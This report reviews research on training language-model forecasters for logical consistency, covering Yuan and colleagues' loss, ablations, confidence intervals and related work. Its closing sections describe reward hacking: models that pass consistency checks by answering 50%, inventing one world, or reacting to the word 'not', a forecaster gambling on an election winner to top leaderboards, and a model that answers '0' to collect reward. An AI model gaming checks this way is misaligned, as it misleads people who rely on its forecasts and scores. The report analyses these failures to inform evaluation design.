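| Proximity | 0 | (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.10²)/5 = 0.0095 |
| Negation penalty | (1.10 − 1)² = 0.010 | (1.05 − 1)² = 0.0025 |
| Partition penalty | (1.20 − 1)² = 0.040 | (1.05 − 1)² = 0.0025 |
| Chain penalty | 5 × 0.05 = 0.250 | 0 |
| Consistency (average of the three penalties) | 0.100 | 0.0017 |
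| Total loss | 0.086 | 0.044 |

If A loses, the Brier score worsens from 0.36 to 0.4225. The total loss still falls, from 0.152 to 0.143, because the lower consistency penalty more than offsets the worse forecast. The revision therefore reduces the total loss for this cluster whoever wins.

The chain penalty makes up five sixths of the original consistency penalty, although the chain has the smallest gap, at 5 points. This is because its hinge, unlike squaring, does not shrink small gaps, and the researchers also multiply the hinge by five. The effect is weaker in longer chains because the penalty averages over neighbouring pairs.

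### Training and testing on different months

The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new questions about future events. Yuan and colleagues divided them by date.

| Set | Release dates of the questions | Questions had to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 March 2025 to 15 February 2026 | before 1 March 2026 |
| Validation | 1 March to 26 April 2026 | before 10 May 2026 |
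| Test | 10 May to 5 July 2026 | in time for the study |

Each set of questions had resolved before the next one began, so the training outcomes couldn't reveal anything that happened in the test period. All the test questions appeared after Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's release and after GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff, so neither model could have memorised the answers. The remaining risk was web search, whose date filter could let some later information through, so the researchers also blocked prediction-market sites.

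The test set consists of the 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions described earlier. The researchers averaged each group separately and weighted the two averages equally, so one market question counts as much as five or six dataset questions.

Training went through the data twice, in batches of about 16 questions. Each batch had to contain whole clusters, since the penalty compares forecasts within a cluster, so a typical batch held two clusters and therefore only two known outcomes. The constraints gave the model a steadier signal than the outcomes did, because they don't depend on chance. The researchers calculated the loss on the validation set after every 20 updates and chose the version of the model with the lowest total, which covered both accuracy and consistency.

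### Results against the raw forecasts

The table compares GPT-5.1's raw forecasts with the revised ones, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the typical gap (the root mean square, as before), except for chains, where it gives the average violation between neighbours.

| Measure | Raw | Revised | Change | Typical gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, original questions | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9% | |
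| Negation | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −89% | 22 to 7 |
| Partition | 0.2237 | 0.0220 | −90% | 47 to 15 |
| Chain | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −83% | 1.9 to 0.3 |

The percentages overstate the improvement for negations and partitions because their errors are squared. A fall of about 90% in squared error means the typical gap shrank by only about two thirds. The chain measure isn't squared, so its 83% fall is the largest improvement of the three. The typical gap between an event and its negation fell from 22 points to 7, which is a great improvement, but the typical gap in a partition's total is still 15 points, which would be awkward for anyone who had to act on the forecasts.

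Minimizing the loss doesn't remove all inconsistency, because closing a gap means moving away from the first forecasts, which the proximity term penalizes. With only that term and a negation penalty, the minimum for a cluster of seven questions with two constraints leaves about an eighth of the original gap. In the test, about a third of the typical gap remained, so most of the remaining gap probably reflects the model's imperfect performance on new questions.

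Much of any Brier score comes from unavoidable uncertainty about the events, so a fall of 0.014 is larger than it may sound. A forecaster whose probabilities were all 12 percentage points away from the true ones would lower its score by about 0.014 if it corrected them all. The three training runs had similar scores, between 0.1369 and 0.1385.

The researchers tested whether chance could explain the improvement by repeatedly drawing random samples of the test questions and recalculating the difference. They report a p-value of 0.0012. This is probably too small, because some dataset questions differ only in their resolution dates, and the calculation treats them as independent. The improvement also appeared on the market questions, which had no such duplicates.

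| | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.145 to 0.129 | 0.158 to 0.146 |
| Typical negation gap, in points | 28 to 9 | 13 to 5 |
| Typical error in a partition's total, in points | 35 to 16 | 57 to 14 |
| Average violation between neighbours in a chain, in points | 2.0 to 0.5 | 1.7 to 0.2 |

These results show that a model can learn to make forecasts that are both more consistent and more accurate. But the consistency penalty may not have caused the gain in accuracy, because the loss also rewards accuracy directly, and a version trained without the penalty had about the same Brier score.

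### Why the negations improved twice as much

The Brier score on the negation questions fell by 20%, from 0.1765 to 0.1411, compared with 9% on the original questions. This is the only direct evidence about forecast accuracy on the generated questions, and it is encouraging because the training never used their outcomes.

However, most of the extra improvement on the negations follows from consistency. If the forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 100%, their squared errors are always equal. GPT-5.1's raw forecasts were better for the original questions than for the negations. Replacing each negation forecast with 100% minus the original forecast would therefore have lowered the negations' Brier score by 14%, to about 0.152, without any new insight into the events. The rest of the negations' improvement is about as large as the improvement on the original questions.

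### What the method leaves inconsistent

Yuan and colleagues name scale as the first limitation. Their second model is fairly small, and cost and running time prevented them from enforcing consistency across large numbers of related forecasts. Even revising the forecast for one original question requires about seven search-equipped forecasts instead of one.

Each original question also has its own cluster, which the model revises separately. If "A wins" and "B wins" are both original questions, nothing compares the two revised forecasts that users receive. They could add up to more than 100% even if the forecasts within each cluster are fully consistent.

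The researchers also note that someone has to supply the model with the relations between questions, and that the method covers only three types of constraint. None of the three involves a conditional question. They suggest extending the method to "soft" constraints and training another model to identify which questions are related and how.

### Has anyone trained the forecaster itself?

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a forecaster itself on violations between related questions, or with violations as the only reward. Unpublished or little-known attempts may exist. A likely place for such work was the 2026 workshop *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence* at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Some of its papers were about projecting forecasts onto a consistent set or repairing them without known outcomes, but none had training on violations in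 its title.

A forecaster trained to be consistent would have a harder task than Yuan and colleagues' second model, which sees the forecasts for an event and its negation side by side. The forecaster sees one question at a time, may find different articles for each, and would have to reach the same view independently. If the training worked, users would get more consistent forecasts from a single call, without a cluster or a second model.

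Paleka and colleagues suggest using their violation metrics as a training objective, with an opponent model that looks for checks the forecaster is likely to fail. *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes the Dutch-book penalty described earlier, also suggests using a second model to invent difficult problems. The questions would come from a list of basic outcomes, such as every combination of rain and dry weather in Boston and New York. The logical relations would be known in advance, so no language model would have to check them, although the forecaster could still misread the wording. This proposal has not been tested. The penalty is meant to supplement other training signals, because a consistent model can still hold arbitrary beliefs.

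In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a looser kind of consistency. They worry that a forecaster trained only on outcomes can earn high rewards by giving extreme probabilities without good reasons, so they suggest adding rewards for its predictions on related subquestions. For a presidential election, the model might also have to predict who will lead the polls in October and whether two candidates will form an alliance.

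Some encouragement for the proposal to train on subquestions comes from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, where the winning AI system considered related possibilities before answering. When asked whether the first fall in GDP would come in the autumn, for example, it also considered summer and winter. But that system didn't learn from violations. The proposed subquestions are also linked to the main question by cause and effect, not by an exact equation that the forecasts could violate. Another model would have to find out what happened and score the answers, so the proposal is closer to training on more outcomes than to adding a consistency penalty.

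### Consistency training outside forecasting

Researchers have trained models for consistency in other tasks, where the word often means something different. *Weather-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about meteorology. Its reward weighted accuracy at 0.6, whether the model's reasoning supported its final answer at 0.3, and format at 0.1. The reasoning component can prevent a model from arguing for one option and choosing another, but it doesn't compare answers to different questions.

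*Self-CTRL* (2026) compares a model's descriptions of its own behaviour with what it actually does. If a model's stated rule implies that it will refuse a request, but it complies, the training can change either the behaviour or the rule. Inconsistent forecasts are similarly ambiguous, because training could resolve the inconsistency by changing any of them.

*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) tries to recover better event probabilities from a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents text, by using the axioms of probability as constraints. This is close to using consistency as the training signal, but the method is meant to extract probabilities that the model already represents rather than change how it forecasts.

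*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares answers to related questions, as forecasting checks do. Its models apply a set of rules to a scenario, and their verdict on the whole set should fit their verdicts on the individual rules. The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on consistent examples, but the models tended to generalise poorly to new scenarios. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward when the overall verdict agreed with the original model's verdicts on each rule and a penalty when the trained model changed those individual verdicts. Like the proximity term in Yuan and colleagues' loss, the penalty makes it harder to gain consistency by abandoning the original judgements.

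Training without any correct answers is riskier because the model may learn a trivial solution. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train language models for consistency across related inputs, therefore recommends combining any consistency loss with one based on correct answers or rewards.

*From Drift to Coherence* describes an experiment in which the main training loss did not use correct answers. The researchers asked a model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities shifted over the first few answers and then settled. This early drift violates the martingale property. The researchers fine-tuned the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones, which they treated as a fixed target.

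The drift fell sharply. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions. The prompt for both versions included five of the model's own sampled answers. The untrained version then needed a long run of further answers to produce its final probabilities, while the trained version gave them immediately. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all answer options, so it can exceed 1.

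| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% to 77.0% | 0.197 to 0.067 | 0.432 to 0.330 |
| AI2-ARC | 80.7% to 80.5% | 0.126 to 0.085 | 0.328 to 0.287 |
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% to 62.2% | 0.128 to 0.157 | 0.509 to 0.512 |

Accuracy barely changed. Calibration improved on two of the three sets and got worse on TinyMMLU. The largest improvement was on CommonsenseQA, the only one of the three that supplied training questions, so some of the benefit may be specific to familiar kinds of question. The researchers conclude that reducing violations of the martingale property doesn't guarantee good calibration. This experiment is the closest to training on violations alone, but it compares repeated answers to the same question and uses only questions with known answers. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a forecaster would learn to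 give consistent probabilities for an event and its negation.

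## Does the accuracy gain come from the consistency training?

The accuracy gain probably doesn't come from the consistency training. Yuan and colleagues trained versions of their second model, each with one part of the method removed. The version trained without the consistency penalty was as accurate as the one trained with the full method. The version that couldn't read GPT-5.1's reasoning lost most of the accuracy gain, although its forecasts were almost as consistent.

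The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's raw forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.1517 on the original questions. Negative numbers are improvements. The first four rows are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Brier score | Negation violations | Partition violations | Chain violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −89% | −90% | −83% |
| Trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −67% | −37% |
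| Trained without related questions | −8.9% | −72% | −57% | −50% |
| Trained without reasoning traces | −2.7% | −85% | −87% | −79% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 as the second model | −5.8% | −22% | −19% | −2% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76% | −21% | −53% |
| Exact projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the constraints | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Forecasts moved towards the cluster's average | −0.9% | −15% | −1% | −24% |
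| Forecasts moved away from 50% | +1.7% | +61% | −5% | +5% |

### Training without the penalty

In this version, the model still read every question, forecast and trace in a cluster, but the loss contained only the Brier score and the proximity term. Its Brier score was 0.1370, compared with 0.1375 for the full method. The consistency penalty therefore did not measurably improve accuracy, but it did make the forecasts considerably more consistent. With the penalty, the typical inconsistency between the forecasts for an event and its negation fell from 15 points to 7, and the typical error in a partition's total fell from 27 points to 15.

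Yuan and colleagues also doubled the weight on outcomes, from 0.33 to 0.66, when they removed the penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. If the extra weight improved accuracy, it could have hidden a small benefit from the penalty. The effect of the extra weight is probably slight, because outcomes already dominated the forecasts for original questions. In the earlier example of a 50% forecast for a type of event that happens 70% of the time, doubling the weight moves the best revised forecast from about 67% to 69%, which improves the expected Brier score by about 0.0005. That is much smaller than the full gain of 0.014, but about as large as the difference between the two versions. A run that dropped the penalty and kept the other two weights in their original ratio would show whether the extra weight hid a benefit.

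Violations fell by 37–67% in this version even though nothing in the loss rewarded consistency and the proximity term pulled forecasts on the generated questions back towards GPT-5.1's inconsistent first forecasts. Presumably the model learned from the original questions how to weigh the evidence in a cluster and applied this to the generated ones. This fits the weak evidence from OpenForecaster-8B that training on outcomes can make a forecaster more consistent as a side effect.

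The side effect was unreliable, though. The three training runs had nearly identical Brier scores, from 0.1366 to 0.1375, but negation violations fell by 38% in one run and by about 60% in the other two. The run with the smallest fall had the best Brier score.

### Training without related questions

In this test, the model read ten separate GPT-5.1 runs on one question instead of one run on each of about seven related questions. It could compare different research on the same event, but it never saw the event alongside its negation. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers scored only the revised version of the first run's forecast, not an average of the ten.

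The Brier score still improved by 8.9%, so most of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on the logical relations between questions. Reading several accounts of the same event seems to work about as well.

But this version still included a form of consistency training. Yuan and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one for disagreement between the ten revised forecasts, calculated as the average squared difference over all pairs. This is effectively a paraphrase check in which the wording never changes. The new penalty may have had little effect, because the model read the same ten traces each time and would probably have reached similar answers anyway. Still, the result doesn't establish that accuracy would have improved as much with neither a consistency penalty nor related questions, since no version removed both.

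### Training without reasoning traces

Without the traces, the model had only the questions and GPT-5.1's first forecasts. It still learned the constraints, and violations fell by 79–87%, but the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

Exact projection, a formula that makes the probabilities consistent by changing them as little as possible, improved accuracy by 2.8% without any training or known outcomes. A model trained to reconcile the probabilities without access to the evidence does about as well. Neither method can determine which of two conflicting forecasts rests on better evidence.

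These two results are also the best evidence that consistency can improve accuracy by itself, but the improvement is small and may not come from the constraints. Projection combines the original forecast with those for about six related questions, so it also uses more of GPT-5.1's research. Averaging ten runs of the original question, without any constraints, improved the score more than twice as much.

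### Accuracy and consistency came apart

The two tests that used GPT-5.1 as the second model show that accuracy and consistency are only loosely connected. In one, GPT-5.1 received the same prompt as the trained model, including the traces, plus an instruction to state a probability. Without any training for the task, its Brier score improved by 5.8%, more than 60% of the full method's gain, but its forecasts were hardly more consistent than before.

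In the other, GPT-5.1 received the questions, the first forecasts and a list of the constraints, but no traces or new evidence. Its instructions were to satisfy every constraint, treat the first forecasts as estimates, and use its own judgement about the events. It removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Projection did better with the same forecasts and constraints, so the loss of accuracy came from the way GPT-5.1 chose among the consistent answers.

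The two prompts differ in both the traces and the constraints, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. The results do show that a second model can improve accuracy while leaving most of the inconsistency, and can remove all the inconsistency while reducing accuracy.

Averaging ten runs achieved about 70% of the full method's accuracy gain. It reduced negation violations by 76%, largely by cancelling random noise, but partition violations by only 21%. One likely reason is that GPT-5.1 gave the members of a partition probabilities that were too high in every run, and averaging can't remove an excess that all the runs share. In another test, the researchers multiplied every forecast by about 0.95, which cut the squared error in partition totals by 20%. The errors before and after imply that the original totals averaged about 127%.

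Simple statistical corrections did little. One moved each forecast towards the average of its cluster, by an amount that depended on how much the ten runs varied. A cluster contains both an event and its negation, so its average doesn't estimate the probability of any particular event. This correction improved the Brier score by only 0.9%, and three variants changed it by between −1.6% and +2.3%. Another correction pushed forecasts away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. It multiplied each forecast's log-odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67%. This made the Brier score slightly worse and negation violations much worse. The full method must therefore do more than make every forecast more or less confident.

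### What carried the gain?

The traces clearly contributed to the accuracy gain, but the effect of training on outcomes is harder to measure because every trained version used them. The trained models with traces did better than untrained GPT-5.1 with traces, which suggests that training on outcomes helped them learn to weigh the evidence. But they were also different models from GPT-5.1, and chance could explain the difference in accuracy. Training on outcomes was of little use without traces, since the version trained that way did no better than projection. The gain most plausibly came from reading several traces together, with some help from training on outcomes.

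Yuan and colleagues interpret the same comparisons differently, writing that related questions, the consistency loss and the traces are each necessary for improving both accuracy and consistency. This is correct if it means that removing any one of the three reduces at least one of the gains. Removing the traces significantly worsened accuracy, and removing either of the others significantly worsened consistency. But only the traces had a measurable effect on accuracy, so the comparisons don't provide evidence that the other two improve it.

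This result is still useful to a developer. The penalty made forecasts more consistent without measurably reducing their accuracy, which was the researchers' goal. Someone who cares only about the Brier score has less reason to use the penalty.

### How large a benefit could the study have missed?

Yuan and colleagues tested each of these comparisons by resampling the test questions, as they had for the gain over the raw forecasts. They compared the methods question by question, which removes most of the noise because a hard question is hard for both methods.

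For the version without the penalty, the p-value was 0.70. If the penalty truly had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 70% of the time. This is sometimes mistaken for proof of no effect. An interval is more informative, and Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*, give a formula for getting one. It first converts the p-value into z, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero:

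z = −0.862 + √(0.743 − 2.404 × ln p)

With p = 0.7039, z is about 0.40. Adding the penalty raised the Brier score by 0.00056, so the standard error is 0.00056/0.40 = 0.0014. The approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side:

0.0006 ± 0.0028, or about −0.002 to +0.003

The penalty could therefore have done anything from improving the Brier score by about 0.002 to worsening it by about 0.003. An improvement of 0.002 would be about a sixth of the full method's gain, so on these figures the penalty may have contributed a little but can't explain most of the gain. The interval is for the whole change between the two versions, including the doubled weight on outcomes. It leaves out random variation between training runs, which would widen it slightly, to about ±0.003.

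The same calculation gives intervals for the other comparisons. Negative differences mean that the full method was more accurate.

| Full method compared with | Difference in Brier score | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency penalty | +0.0006 | 0.70 | −0.002 to +0.003 |
| No related questions | −0.0007 | 0.78 | −0.005 to +0.004 |
| Average of ten runs | −0.0042 | 0.21 | −0.011 to +0.002 |
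| Untrained GPT-5.1 with traces | −0.0053 | 0.17 | −0.013 to +0.002 |
| Exact projection | −0.0099 | 0.0014 | −0.016 to −0.004 |
| No reasoning traces | −0.0101 | 0.0002 | −0.015 to −0.005 |
| Raw forecasts | −0.0141 | 0.0012 | −0.023 to −0.006 |

The full method's advantage in accuracy over averaging ten runs is not significant. A developer who wants only accuracy could average ten runs without training the model, but averaging helps only if the runs differ, and GPT-OSS-120B's rarely did in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. The full method was significantly better than the ten-run average on all three kinds of consistency violation.

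The test set has too few questions to detect a small benefit from the penalty. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.001 would require about 15 times as many.

### Questions that share an outcome

As mentioned earlier, a weakness of the p-values is that they treat different dates of one question as independent. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes each dataset question at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. If a share price jumps in the first week and stays high, the 7-day, 30-day and 90-day versions of a question about it can all resolve yes. A method that gave the rise a higher probability then gets credit for it three times. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that these versions can be dependent even when an analysis treats them as separate questions. When Yuan and colleagues resampled, they kept each original question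 together with its generated ones, but not with the same question at other dates.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for dependence among related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but increased it by only about 10% on another.

Repeated dates are probably less of a problem here than in the worst of those cases. The earliest test questions appeared on 10 May 2026, so none with a horizon of 180 days or more can have resolved yet, and each dataset question can appear at most three times. The 243 market questions have no duplicates and count for half the score, so they contribute about 85% of the variance if score differences vary about equally in both groups. Under that assumption, the standard error would grow by only about 14% even if all three versions of every dataset question were perfectly correlated.

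Events that affect many different questions may be a bigger problem. ForecastBench releases questions every two weeks, so the test set came from about five releases. A fall in the stock market could decide dozens of questions at once. *Dutch Books for Language Models*, which also used stock data, resampled whole dates to account for this. A similar analysis of the 2026 test would have few dates to resample.

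The full method's advantage over the raw forecasts would no longer be significant at the 5% level if the true standard error were about 1.7 times the estimate. More dependence would also widen the interval for the penalty's effect to include larger benefits and larger harms.

### The missing experiments

The researchers did not train any version on consistency violations without also using outcomes. Such a version would read the same traces, but its loss would contain only the penalty for violations and the proximity term. If its accuracy improved by about 3%, it would probably have learned little more than projection. A much larger improvement would suggest that it had learned to use the evidence by being trained for consistency, although the researchers would also have to compare it with an untrained copy of the same model.

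The experiments also lack a version with neither traces nor the penalty, which is needed to measure the penalty's effect without traces. The penalty added nothing measurable when the model could read the evidence, but it might help a model that can't.

The closest substitute for the experiment without outcomes comes from *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a single-author paper from September 2026 that has not been peer-reviewed. It trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge facts, such as which of two mountains is higher. Some versions were also trained with a penalty equal to the profit from betting on contradictions between the model's answers, either to a statement and its negation or to the same question in Russian and English.

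In the first experiment, the loss rewarded correct answers to some factual questions but didn't check the model's probabilities for the statements used in the bets against the truth. In two of the four training runs, the model became consistent at the expense of accuracy. Average accuracy on new facts was 79%, compared with 86% for models trained without the consistency penalty. A second experiment added a Brier score for the statements whose truth was known. Accuracy was 85% with the penalty and 83% without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

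In the second experiment, as in the 2026 forecasting result, the penalty greatly improved consistency but had no clear effect on accuracy. A further test dropped the penalty but kept the added Brier score, which scores the model against the correct answers. The median negation violation fell from 0.28 to 0.12, compared with 0.0015 when the penalty was included. Disagreement between the Russian and English questions did not fall without the penalty. These results come from small models and settled facts, so they are only suggestive about forecasting.

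Yuan and colleagues also measured consistency only on negations, partitions and chains, the three relations they penalised in training. The test questions were new, but the model may have learned only three rules about how numbers should fit together. Their version without the penalty partly addresses this, because its training didn't target any of the three relations, and its violations still fell by 37–67%. Adding the penalty brought violations to 83–90% below the raw forecasts, but this further reduction came from training on the checks themselves and might not extend to other relations.

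Other experiments give some reason to expect partial transfer. In the second experiment of *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, the penalty also reduced violations of a rule the models weren't trained on: if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The average violation was 0.0015 with the penalty, compared with 0.020 for models trained only on facts and 0.0036 before any training. In the first experiment, however, compared with the original model, training did not clearly reduce violations of a rule about two statements both being true.

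Conditional questions would test the forecasting model particularly well, because it couldn't pass them by hedging. The questions already exist, since Chandak and colleagues ran all ten checks from Paleka and colleagues on another trained forecaster.

Researchers could also use ForecastBench's original design to test consistency and accuracy together. Half of its first 1,000 questions each combined two ordinary questions. Forecasters gave a probability for each of the four possible results: both events happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four probabilities must add up to 100%, and the ones for "both" and "only the first" must add up to the forecast for the first event. All four forecasts can be scored once both ordinary questions resolve. Researchers could check whether a model trained on other relations gives consistent answers to these questions, and later whether the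 answers were accurate.

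## Can a model learn to pass the checks without forecasting better?

In principle, a model can learn to pass all ten checks without forecasting better, because passing them requires no knowledge of the future. Training that rewards only consistency gives the true probabilities no higher reward than any other consistent set. Nobody seems to have trained a forecaster this way, so the best evidence about what would happen comes from similar training on factual and mathematical questions.

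### Two forecasters that know nothing

The table shows the three checks that a constant forecast of 50% fails. The last column is for a forecaster that invents one future and treats it as certain. In that future, the United States doesn't pass the AI law from the earlier example and Canada adopts its policy.

| Check | Always 50% | Arbitrage metric | One invented world |
|---|---|---|---|
| But | 50% against 50% + 50% | 0.170 | 100% = 0 + 100% |
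| Conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% against 50% | 0.069 | 0 × any answer = 0 |
| Chained conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% against 50% | 0.185 | 0 × any answers = 0 |

A program that gives the same answer to every question, without reading any of them, has an average inconsistency score of 0.042 across the ten checks. Lower scores are better, so it would have beaten o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, which scored 0.06.

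A model can pass every check by inventing one possible outcome for the world and answering every question with 0% or 100% to match it. A bettor who trades against these answers makes no profit if that outcome occurs, so no set of bets guarantees a profit. But the forecasts can be very inaccurate. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.30 if the event happens in the invented world and 0.70 if it doesn't. Answering 50% would score 0.25, and answering 70% would score 0.21.

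A model that sees each question separately would have to invent the same world every time, which sounds difficult. Assuming the outcome of just one important event is easier. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 that answers questions about 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. A good forecaster would average over the two possible election winners. To top a leaderboard, a forecaster might instead assume that one candidate wins.

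Suppose that many questions each have a 90% chance of resolving yes if one candidate becomes president and 10% if the other does, and that the election is a coin flip. The honest forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster that gambles on the first candidate winning gives 90% on every question. Its expected score is 0.09 if it guesses right and 0.73 if it guesses wrong, for an average of 0.41. Half the time it beats the honest forecast, and its probabilities are logically consistent either way. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models gamble in this way, because the models aren't consistent enough, but consistency training could make them consistent enough.

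The conditional and chained conditional checks were among those that tracked accuracy best across the 2024 forecasters, perhaps because a model can't pass them by hedging. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and nobody had trained those forecasters to pass the checks. A model whose probabilities describe an invented world can pass the conditional checks as easily as the rest.

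### Subtler ways to remove a violation

A model can also reduce its violations through small changes that add nothing to its knowledge, such as reacting to the wording of a question. Suppose a model answers 30% to every plainly worded question and 70% to any question containing "not" or "fail to". It passes the negation check without considering what the question is about. The check can't distinguish this model from one that makes a real forecast and then correctly subtracts that forecast from 100% to answer the negation.

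On nested questions, a model can take a different shortcut by giving every question the same probability, which always satisfies the constraint. If an event has a 10% chance of happening by 2027, 25% by 2028 and 45% by 2030, a model that gives one probability for all three dates passes the check, even though its forecast is wrong for at least two of them.

| Forecasts | Violation | Total squared distance from the true probabilities |
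|---|---|---|
| 12%, 30%, 28% | 2 points | 0.032 |
| 12%, 29%, 29% (nearest consistent forecasts) | none | 0.028 |
| 25%, 25%, 25% | none | 0.063 |

The flat forecasts remove the violation but double the error, because they no longer distinguish between the deadlines.

Training can also worsen a good forecast to make it consistent with a bad one. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%, and a model gives it 50% but gives its negation only 5%. Projection would raise the forecast for the event to 72.5%. Gradient descent on the squared penalty can raise it further, because the same change in log-odds moves a forecast of 50% much more than one of 5%, regardless of which is accurate. If training adjusts the two log-odds independently and nothing else affects them, the forecasts end at about 89% for the event and 11% for its negation.

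### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Paleka and colleagues apply it to consistency as a training metric, citing ArbitrageForecaster, which became more consistent but not reliably more accurate.

Before any consistency training, general capability probably explains part of the link between low violations and accuracy. Once training rewards low violations, it rewards any change that lowers them, whether or not forecasts become more accurate. For example, a model can lower violations by copying its forecast from one deadline to the next, which is easier to learn than how quickly governments pass laws.

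### Why contrast-consistent search needs a confidence term

Researchers had already encountered the 50% problem in work on facts. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out, without using any correct answers, what a language model represents as true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small classifier called a probe. The probe takes the model's activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text.

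The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is the squared negation penalty that Yuan and colleagues later used for forecasts. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to prevent this.

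| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why the confidence term isn't enough by itself, since a probe could satisfy it by rejecting both statements.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. However, the loss is the same if every answer is reversed, so the researchers tried both ways of reading the probe's output and reported the more accurate one.

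The later paper *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that any rule for sorting questions into "yes" and "no" can reach a loss of zero, so a low loss guarantees little about what a probe has learned. A probe could reach zero by outputting "yes" for every question with an even number of letters, as long as it gave the opposite answer for the contrasting statement. The rule a probe learns therefore depends on which features stand out in the model's activations.

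The most obvious difference between the two statements is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". Burns and colleagues tried to remove this difference by subtracting the average activation of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and likewise for the "no" statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the next most prominent feature may still be something other than knowledge. A forecaster that detects "not" and answers with one minus its original probability is also exploiting a difference in wording.

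The confidence term would also be a poor fit for forecasting. Whether cats are mammals is already settled, so a probe that finds the answer should output 0% or 100%. But 70% can be the best possible forecast for a future event, and the term would penalise it by 0.09. It would stop the model from always answering 50% by pushing it towards certainty about a made-up set of outcomes.

### When agreement is the reward

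Since 2025, researchers have tested a similar idea on mathematics and science problems by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The model answers each problem several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward. This should help as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

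*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time. Training makes the model perfectly consistent whether its success rate rises or falls. The rate rises towards 100% if no wrong answer is as common as the right one, and falls towards zero if the model gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time.

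*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a cruder failure. A small model trained on science problems learned to give "0" as its final answer to every question, even when it could solve the problem. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams, then answered 0 and earned the full reward.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of three models fell sharply under majority-vote training, but a method that also used rephrased versions of the problems kept accuracy stable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that majority-vote rewards can change a model in much the same way as rewards for verified answers. Randomly corrupting up to 30% of the correct labels didn't change the direction of the updates, because unrelated errors cancelled out. Training on verified answers still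 produced more accurate majority votes. The paper concludes that a model's own labels can replace verification if its errors are few and specific to individual problems, but should fail if the errors are shared across problems, as with common misconceptions.

Forecasting seems closer to the bad case, because related forecasts can share mistakes, as GPT-5.1's apparently did on partitions. But logical checks are harder to satisfy than agreement between repeated attempts. A model that always answered "0" would give the same answer on every attempt but fail every negation check.

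### Which defences would work?

Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random, which would make it hard for a model to specialise in one relation. If a trainer picked three of the ten checks at random, there would be a 71% chance of including at least one that a constant 50% forecast fails, so a model that hedged this way would soon be penalised. Random choice would not catch a model whose forecasts consistently describe an invented world, because they would pass every check.

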